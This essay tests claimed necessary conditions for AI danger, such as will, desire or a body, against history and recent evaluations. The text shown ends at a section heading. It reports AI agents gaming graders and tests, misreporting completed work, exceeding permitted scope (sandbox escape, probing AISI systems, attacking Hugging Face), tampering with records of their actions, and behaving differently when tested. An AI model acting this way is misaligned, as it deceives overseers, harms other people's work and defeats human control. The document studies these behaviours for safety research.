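# Claimed Necessary Conditions for AI Danger, and How Each Has Held Up

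## What the claims say and what would refute them

Worries about losing control of AI systems are nearly as old as the field of AI. One common answer is that an AI could be dangerous only if it had some property that the machines of the day lack, such as a will, desires, an instinct to survive, consciousness, a body, general intelligence, or the freedom to act without permission. People have given answers like this since at least 1960, and AI systems have changed enough since then that many of the answers can now be checked against what the systems have done.

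In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to "relax" about malevolent AI because "volitional or intentional" machines were still a long way off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that evolution gave humans the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Others argue that software without a body cannot hurt anybody.

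LeCun's argument and the one about bodies both appear in computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which surveys some three dozen objections to worrying about AI. Only some of these are claims about a necessary condition, and most of those are among the objections he classes as technical. They include the claims that AI cannot be conscious, that it can remain a tool, that it has no body, and that it will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. Many of the other objections are of a different kind, such as that superintelligence is centuries away, that climate change matters more, or that regulation will take care of the problem. A longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, adds many more examples, including claims that only humans can have certain abilities.

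Both surveys argue for one side. Yampolskiy compares the sceptics to people who deny climate change and ends with proposals for reducing their number, though he concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems, which nobody can yet test. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections by the type of mistaken thinking each involves, so they judge each objection to be wrong before examining it. The surveys are useful as an index of what people have claimed, but at least one of their replies, discussed below, fails.

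### Necessary conditions and counterexamples

A necessary condition for a result is something the result cannot happen without. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a condition is necessary. For example, hydrogen burns in chlorine, so oxygen is not necessary for fire. The claim "AI is harmless until it has X" means that any AI system that does harm has X, so a single case of harm by a system without X refutes it. A system that has X and does no harm does not refute it, because the claim is not that X is enough to cause harm. Years without harm do little to confirm the claim if the systems of those years were too weak to do harm with or without X.

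Showing that an AI can do harm without consciousness removes one reason for calm, but it leaves open how likely the harm is. The critic may also retreat to the weaker claim that harm without X is possible but rare. A single case doesn't refute that claim. Testing it requires data on how often such harm occurs, which is hard to get.

These claims are reassuring only with a second premise, that machines lack X now and will continue to lack it for some time. Brooks's advice to relax depended on both premises. Three things can therefore happen to such a claim over time. Someone can find a counterexample. Machines can acquire X, in which case the claim may still be true but reads more like a warning than a reassurance. Or the claim's defenders can redefine X, like a chemist who responds to the chlorine flame by ruling that only burning in oxygen counts as fire.

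*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper, contains a good example of redefinition. It reconstructs three sceptical arguments, found mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and tests them premise by premise. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) One argument has the premise that human frailty, such as ignorance, carelessness or greed, is a necessary condition of AI threatening human extinction. As a counterexample, the paper imagines researchers who work separately and do nothing blameworthy, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender of the premise can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. Swoboda and colleagues allow that this answer has merit, but if every alleged counterexample involves frailty, then so does every harm that any technology has ever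 done, and the premise is uninformative about AI.

Redefining a condition after a counterexample can be legitimate, because people often state conditions loosely and the counterexample can help them say what they meant. A fair test is whether the new definition still allows, in advance, for some observable case that would refute the claim. Loose wording is common. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unspoken. When somebody says that AI would need "real" goals, they probably haven't said what "real" means.

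### Four kinds of danger

The word "danger" needs as much care as the property does. It covers at least four things.

1. Accidents. A system fails, or does what someone told it to do with results that nobody wanted.
2. Misuse. A person sets out to do harm and uses AI to do it.
3. Unauthorised acts by the system itself. It goes beyond what the people in charge permitted, whether or not much harm follows.
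4. Catastrophic loss of control. AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, nobody can stop or correct them in time, and the damage is vast.

Misuse requires very little of an AI system. Swoboda and colleagues cite a program for designing medicines that researchers easily turned to generating thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. Nobody supposes that the program had a will or a survival instinct, and any malice would have come from the people using it. For unauthorised acts, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides a useful measure called "overreach", which is how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, with little human input. Examples of overreach include breaking out of a sandbox,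 the sealed-off environment in which developers run untrusted software, and acquiring resources that the agent was not meant to have. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Official risk categories often don't match these distinctions. The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and broader harms to society, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). "Malfunctions" covers any system that fails or operates outside its intended limits, so it includes both a chatbot's wrong answer and a machine that nobody can switch off. Swoboda and colleagues instead separate accidents and misuse from systems with goals of their own. They observe that scenarios involving such goals typically assume general intelligence or more, while misuse scenarios do not. A property may therefore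 be necessary for one danger and irrelevant to another.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car is conscious. This example refutes the claim that a machine must be conscious to do any harm. By itself, it does not refute the claim that a machine must be conscious to take power from humanity, because a car crash is an accident in which nobody loses control of civilisation. To address that larger claim, the institute adds that what matters to people is what a system does, not what it feels. This step is sound if a system without feelings could do all the same things as one with them. Someone who believes that planning against human opposition requires consciousness will deny that it could, and the car example does not show that they are wrong.

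It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and narrow a broad claim after meeting a counterexample. A critic who says without qualification that AI "can't hurt us" without a body has made a claim about all four kinds of danger, so an accident or a fraud is a fair counterexample. If he replies that he was thinking of robot armies, that may well be true, but it is a narrower claim than the one he made.

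Evidence about one of the four kinds can bear on another. A loss of control would consist largely of unauthorised acts that people failed to stop, so if an agent without X breaks out of a sandbox, one part of a loss of control does not need X. The critic can still say that other parts do, such as keeping the effort up for months or winning against organised resistance. An accident usually shows less, because it is relevant to loss of control only where the two would share a mechanism. One possible shared mechanism is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a goal or score while defeating its purpose.

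### Disputed properties

Often the two sides agree about what a system did but disagree about whether it had X. Suppose an agent copies files it had no permission to touch, and people disagree about whether it *wanted* to. If it had no desires, then AI can act against its users' wishes without them, and the claim that desires are necessary is false. If it did have desires, the condition has been met. Either way, the absence of desires is no longer a reason to expect that agents will stay within bounds.

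The argument is valid and has the advantage that nobody must first settle what goes on in a machine's mind, but "desires" must mean the same thing in both branches. The Future of Life Institute's other example, a heat-seeking missile, has a goal in a thin sense, because the simplest explanation of its path is that it is trying to hit a target. It presumably has no felt goal, meaning a sense of purpose. If a critic says that a machine needs felt goals to be dangerous, the missile is a counterexample, at least for the kind of danger a missile poses. If he says that it needs thin goals, the missile meets the condition, and so do a great many other machines. Both replies are fair, but it is equivocation to claim that the missile's thin goals meet a condition that was about felt goals. The critic equivocates too if he defends the claim in the thin sense, where it is plausible, and then takes comfort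 from the lack of felt goals.

The argument can also fail in two other ways. First, some properties come in degrees. An agent might have enough foresight to copy a file but not nearly enough to keep up a deception for a year, so it "has foresight" but lacks the amount a catastrophe would take. A critic who means the larger amount should say roughly how much. Second, if a person told the agent to copy the files, the event was misuse or just obedience, and it doesn't affect a claim about unauthorised acts.

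### Winfield's chain of ifs

Some sceptics name several conditions at once. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, argued that the feared outcome depends on a series of ifs:

1. if people build an AI equivalent to a human in intelligence,
2. and if it comes to understand how it works,
3. and if it then improves itself until it is superintelligent,
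4. and if it begins, by accident or malice, to consume resources,
5. and if people fail to pull the plug,

then there may be a serious problem. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, whom Yampolskiy quotes, draws the general moral: doomsday scenarios rest on long sequences of contingencies, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is incorrect, because AI is already harmful in its current state. The reply misses. Winfield's chain leads to loss of control, and the harms of current AI are for the most part accidents and misuse.

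Better objections concern the arithmetic. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. That looks reassuring, but much of the reassurance comes from the number of steps. At 80 per cent a step, the result would be 33 per cent.

The multiplication is correct only if each step's figure is its probability *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, which people find hard to estimate.

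| Step | Chance, given all earlier steps | Chance, judged from today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-equivalent AI | 50% | 50% |
| It understands how it works | 70% | 35% |
| It improves itself | 80% | 28% |
| It consumes resources | 60% | 17% |
| People fail to pull the plug | 60% | 10% |
| Product of the column | 10% | 0.08% |

The two columns describe the same beliefs. Each figure on the right is lower because it already includes the chance that an earlier step failed, so the last figure in that column, 10 per cent, is already the answer. Multiplying the right-hand figures together counts the same doubts repeatedly and gives a result more than a hundred times too low. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's first nomination. When Silver estimated Trump's chances in the later stages,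 he was probably still picturing the Trump of his original model, not one who had already won every earlier stage.

In Winfield's chain the steps depend strongly on one another because they share causes. If engineers have built a human-equivalent AI, then AI turned out to be easier than the doubters thought, which makes further improvement more likely too. The step in which people fail to pull the plug depends even more clearly on the earlier ones. Swoboda and colleagues examine a closely related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can intervene: it can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources the machine needs, keep it away from weapons, and finally switch it off. They answer that the same ability would get a superintelligence past every checkpoint after the building stage. A system clever enough to get resources without help is probably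 clever enough to prepare for being switched off. In this answer they rely heavily on defining superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain, and they say little about systems that fall short of that. They are more hopeful about the checkpoint before building, though they note that people would have to recognise the danger and then cooperate, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

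The other weakness is that the product gives the probability of only one route to the outcome, so it is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome itself. The two are equal only if every step is necessary, which has to be argued for each step. If human engineers could make a system superintelligent by ordinary research, the outcome could occur without the third step, self-improvement. If Winfield's chain has a probability of 3 per cent, the route through human engineers has a probability of 5 per cent, and the two are independent, then the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95), or about 8 per cent.

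Those who fear AI can abuse this second point as readily as sceptics abuse multiplication. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many alternative routes and overestimating each one a little can produce an alarming total. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a total of about 40 per cent. If the correct figure for each was 1 per cent, the total should have been under 10 per cent.

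Non-sceptics also describe chains of conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an illustrative sequence in which technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery fail one after another. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, optimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.5 premises and pessimistic ones on 5.9, so an objection to long arguments would also apply to the sceptics' arguments.

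Winfield drew a moderate conclusion from his chain. As Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note, he advised caution and preparation without obsession. A few weeks later, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) added an argument that does not depend on the multiplication. He wrote that anyone asked to imagine that faster-than-light travel is coming can be frightened by its possible abuses, and meanwhile stops thinking about climate change and bioterrorism. That is a fair warning about attention, but the comparison is weak because nobody was building a faster-than-light drive. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat the standard answer to a similar joke about overpopulation on Mars, which is that people are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable.

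### What each kind of evidence can show

Four sorts of evidence bear on these claims, and they differ in which dangers they reach.

Incident databases collect recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They are a natural place to look for counterexamples, since one well-documented entry can refute a claim that a kind of harm cannot happen without a given condition. The great majority of entries are accidents or misuse. An event is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, and the databases seldom record how many systems ran without trouble, so a rising count may reflect more harm, wider use or more diligent reporting. An empty category is weak evidence that a kind of harm cannot happen, especially for a complete loss of control on the largest scale, which might leave nobody to report it.

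Catalogues of specification gaming list cases in which a system found an unintended way to score well. These cases show that a system can defeat its designers' purpose without malice. But people compile the catalogues by picking striking cases, many of them from games and simulations where nothing was at stake, so the catalogues don't show how often specification gaming happens. They also don't show whether it could cause a disaster.

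Unlike people who collect incidents, researchers who stage an evaluation can put a system in a situation that would be reckless to allow in real use, vary one factor at a time, and see whether the behaviour persists without X. A staged case may be enough to refute a claim that some behaviour is *impossible* without X. It is a much poorer guide to propensity, which is how readily a system does something rather than whether it can, because the scenario may be contrived or may all but invite the bad behaviour. The system may also notice that it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report, warns that models can change their behaviour depending on whether they are in testing or in real use. This evaluation awareness can mislead in both directions, since a model might behave better because it suspects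 a test, or might play the villain because it takes the scenario for fiction.

Investigations of real events are less open to the objection that they are contrived. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry, which illustrate the limits of such work. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, nearly all from a single week. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards or the full extent of the security breach. The inquiry can therefore provide a lot of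 evidence about unauthorised acts, but much less about how close anyone came to losing control.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* noted further limits of the findings, several of them drawn from the full report. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, so they could not rerun events with one factor changed. They relied on AI to read the transcripts, chiefly a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. Some of the agents had also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, though Greenblatt reports that the investigators did not see them succeed in altering the original transcripts from that week.

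## A will of its own

In a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that machines that learn could become dangerous. *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960 and, in September, a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from its own games. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, so it does only what a person has told it to do. People who call AI "only a tool" are mostly still using his argument.

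### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how the game-playing machines of the time worked. A simple machine evaluates features of each possible move, such as the pieces it wins or loses and how freely the pieces can then travel, gives each feature a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops occasionally to review past games, calculates which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and uses those weights when it resumes play. The programmer supplies the list of features, but the machine works out the weights from past games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and that its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

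Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His graver example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Neither machine needs a will of its own to cause such harm, because each pursues a purpose it was given that leaves out something important.

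Wiener expected the man in the street to object that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Ada Lovelace had expressed this idea more than a century earlier, in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Lovelace was warning her readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. Wiener objected to the further inference that if a machine produces nothing new, people can always step in and change course.

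Samuel defended the view that Wiener had rejected, in almost the same words. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out that was not put in, except in the occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

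Wiener would probably have rejected that choice. The historian Hong explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that cyberneticists saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because feedback accounts for both. On that view, it is enough that a machine steers towards something, and whether it also has a will in some deeper sense doesn't affect where it ends up.

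The disagreement is largely about what "put in" means. Samuel put in the features and the method of learning, but he can't have put in the moves that beat him, or he would have seen them coming. A few years later Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it. That is true, but a mathematician who has accepted a set of axioms can still be astonished by a theorem. "Nothing comes out that was not put in" is correct if it means that everything a machine does has its causes in its program and data, but that is not reassuring. It would be very reassuring if a machine did nothing its programmer did not foresee or want, but Samuel's program was already a counterexample to the claim about foresight.

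His "subsidiary intentions" have the same weakness. A machine may derive them from the programmer's aim by sound rules and still end up with intentions that appal the programmer. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals favour the same subsidiary ones, builds on this possibility.

Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had gone on to develop "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This is a fair description of computers up to 1981. But learning machines controlled very little by then, so two decades without a disaster were weak evidence about what they would do with more power.

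Samuel also quotes the earlier paper, from 1952, in which Wiener says that the danger of machines is that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. Wiener therefore agreed with Samuel that machines had no will, but he still considered them dangerous, though Samuel read the paper as complacent. Wiener had been less calm in a 1949 essay, later quoted by Vice, which warned that each degree of independence people give a machine is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes".

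The belief that AI must have a will of its own to be dangerous has persisted. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that people who worry about AI confuse real advances in one aspect of it with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He may be right about how hard that task is, but the difficulty is reassuring only if AI can't be dangerous without that kind of intelligence.

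### Getting what you asked for

Wiener's bottle factory is an early description of specification gaming. The process has three steps.

1. A designer wants some outcome, such as a boat that races well. Call its true value V. The designer cannot write V down in a form that a computer can measure.
2. So the designer writes a score, R, which the computer can measure and which goes up and down with V in all the cases that come to mind.
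3. The system tries out behaviours, or variations on itself, and keeps whatever raises R.

V plays no part in the third step. If some behaviour within reach has a low V but a higher R than honest effort can achieve, a thorough enough search will find it and keep it. A weak search may miss it, so better search makes this kind of failure more likely unless the score improves too. Samuel's rule allowed one exception, malfunction, but this failure is not a malfunction, because every part works as designed.

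The standard example comes from Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, who in 2016 described a system the company had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but they used the game's points as the score, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the system scored on average 20 per cent more than human players did.

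If the average human score is 100, the circling boat scores 120. The search keeps the larger number, and neither number shows that the game was a race. A small bonus for finishing would not have helped. With a bonus of 10, finishing would score 110, and the boat would still circle for 120. To set the bonus correctly, the designers would have had to know about the lagoon, and the problem arose because they didn't.

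Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of such cases since 2018. Most of the well-known ones are old and come from systems far simpler than today's. One program for playing old video games paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose, so that the game never ended. In another case, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes, people watched a simulated claw and rewarded it when it seemed to have grasped a ball. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from where they were watching. The score in that case was human approval, so having a person judge the behavior does not by itself close the gap between R and V.

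*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. One group used a program that repairs software to fix a faulty sorting routine, and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired routine returned an empty list, which passed the test because it had no numbers out of order. Another researcher wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and got tall creatures that somersaulted, swinging their feet into the air without jumping.

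The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria contributed an unsettling case. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The population evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, but kept copying quickly elsewhere. The organisms were short computer programs, and the deletions had produced this behaviour by removing the fast copiers that behaved the same way in both places, though an outsider could easily describe it as deceit.

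These systems defeated their designers' purposes without a will of their own, but they harmed nobody. In a medical example with more serious stakes, Zech and colleagues trained a model in 2018 to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model learned partly to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero uses the case to point out that the problem does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is training by rewards. It can arise wherever one measure stands in for another.

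The training people give modern systems still produces behaviour that nobody intended. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had rewarded a "Nerdy" style to give the model some personality, and Rogero recounts that this reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained new models on the results, which strengthened the tendency.

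### Would a clever machine know better?

One could reply that the boat had no way of knowing there was a race, whereas a machine clever enough to be a threat would know what people want. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, argued along these lines in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so it makes no sense to imagine that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would wreck it through an elementary misunderstanding.

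Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in 2014. He considered an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip, even though it knows its makers would be horrified. He argued that such an AI would have to treat its own reasoning as infallible despite overwhelming evidence that the reasoning had gone wrong. An AI that handled evidence so badly, he concluded, would make mistakes everywhere and never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

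The usual answer is that a machine can know what its makers meant without caring about it, a point Rob Bensinger made in the title of his 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. The makers' horror is evidence of an error only if the machine's aim is to do what they meant. If its aim is a high score, or happiness as some formula measures it, the machine can take full account of their horror and still pursue that aim. Wiener had seen a similar difficulty in slavery. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but he held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

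For a long time nobody could test this, because no system understood instructions well enough. Language models do, so researchers can now look for a model that can tell a shortcut is unwanted and takes it anyway.

METR, the evaluation organisation, reported such cases in June 2025. Models given programming tasks sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem, and they disavowed such shortcuts when METR asked about them. METR also tried changing the instructions. In the results that Rogero reproduces, the model cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, and in 80 per cent when also asked not to cheat. It cheated in 70 per cent when asked not to "reward hack" or when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and in 95 per cent when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. All these figures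 are multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences may well be chance. But no wording came close to stopping the behaviour, so it is hard to blame unclear instructions.

A defender of Pinker can say that the models hadn't really understood, and some evidence supports this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its own tests of how well models can hack into simulated computer systems. The tests set explicit limits on what is allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to go outside the limits at least some of the time. When AISI later asked about these actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. They often presented them as allowed, and AISI accepts that some of this may be honest misunderstanding. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers similar evidence.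 In 72 per cent of the episodes it recorded, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation in other cases AISI saw, where models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and made exceptions for itself. A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable record of why it acts, but it does show that the model had the relevant fact available and acted anyway.

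The reason probably lies in training. A grader, usually another program, scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a cheat gets past the grader, training strengthens cheating, whatever the model understands about the task. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by teaching versions of OpenAI's model o3 that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers another, then observing which preference the model followed. As Rogero summarises the result, o3 strongly favoured the grader's preference, and more so the longer it had trained.

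Pinker was right that understanding would come with intelligence, and today's models are much better than the boat was at working out what people mean. But in the systems that exist, understanding has not brought obedience with it. Loosemore can reply that none of them is superintelligent, and that a machine with this sort of inconsistency could never become so. However, a model that aims at the score is acting consistently, even though its actions conflict with what its users want.

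### How often current models cheat

Some of the highest rates of this behaviour come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts, according to Rogero, on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, which asks a model to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents of misconduct in the report and says that at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks involved cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished.

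Task difficulty seems to matter a good deal. Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have worked against a less secure set-up.

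The most direct comparison between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary work, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up storage space that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using, and finishes without reporting what it did. The results for some of the models were as follows.

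| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst model, cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, the best. It does not plausibly have 80 times as much will, so whether a model has a will is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. How the developer trained the model is a better predictor. The variation within a single company supports this, as cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

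The evidence on whether more capable models cheat less is mixed. Some of the newest and most capable models in the table cheat least, which fits Pinker's view, but AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Rogero collects several studies with conflicting results. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, found the same, except for Anthropic's. SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less. Together, these results suggest that capability alone doesn't make models behave well or badly.

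Gray Swan's figures need some caution. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so its place relative to its neighbours in the table means little, though the gap between 4 and 60 per cent is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Measured rates also depend on how hard testers look for cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST had cautioned that its figures showed what its tools had detected and were not absolute claims about any model. When Kouremetis's firm, Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, it found that 37.1 per cent of all passes under the ordinary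 instructions involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent.

A very low score may not be good news either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way, but took some comfort from how obvious the cheating was. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed far less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's organisms learned to avoid detection without knowing that anyone was watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent may be genuine, but it is evidence about how the model behaves on tests, and METR gave little weight to benchmarks of this kind in its own risk report.

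Cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people working with coding agents and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one collection contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, and rated about 79 per cent of all the complaints as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so they show that ordinary users encounter the problem but not how common it is. Even an agent that cheats on only 0.8 per cent of tasks will cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

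### What is left of Samuel's view

Samuel's argument still stands as a claim about causes. People built the graders, chose the tasks and decided to keep training on attempts that had cheated, so any intentions the machine has came from people, through its training.

It is also useful because it indicates where to intervene. In the Dreadnode study, strict instructions that listed what was forbidden and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though eight models still passed by cheating and four cheated more under some of the warnings. Rogero finds general agreement that tasks with fewer loopholes produce less cheating. Anthropic has had some success with telling the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable. A model that then exploits the score is following instructions, and it is less likely to go on to deceive in other situations,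 although nobody fully understands why.

People can also make these choices badly. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in early July 2026 that its models had been exploiting an internal system for over two months, but it patched the holes and continued training, and the attack on Hugging Face came days later. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and the account reflects that position. But Samuel's principle supports Rogero's criticism of OpenAI, since it places responsibility with the people who ran the training.

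Samuel's principle is no longer reassuring. He wrote in 1960 that a machine will not and cannot do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Today's agents have done things their instructions expressly forbade, using methods nobody gave them. A defender can stretch "instructed" to cover everything training produces, but then even a machine that ruined its owner would be following instructions, and no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim.

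An AI can therefore cause accidents, or go beyond what people have permitted, without a will of its own. It is less clear whether a catastrophic loss of control requires one. The cheating in these studies nearly always serves the task at hand and ends when the task does. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. So far, this evidence includes no counterexample to the view that only a will could keep a machine working against people for months or years.

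## Desires and malice

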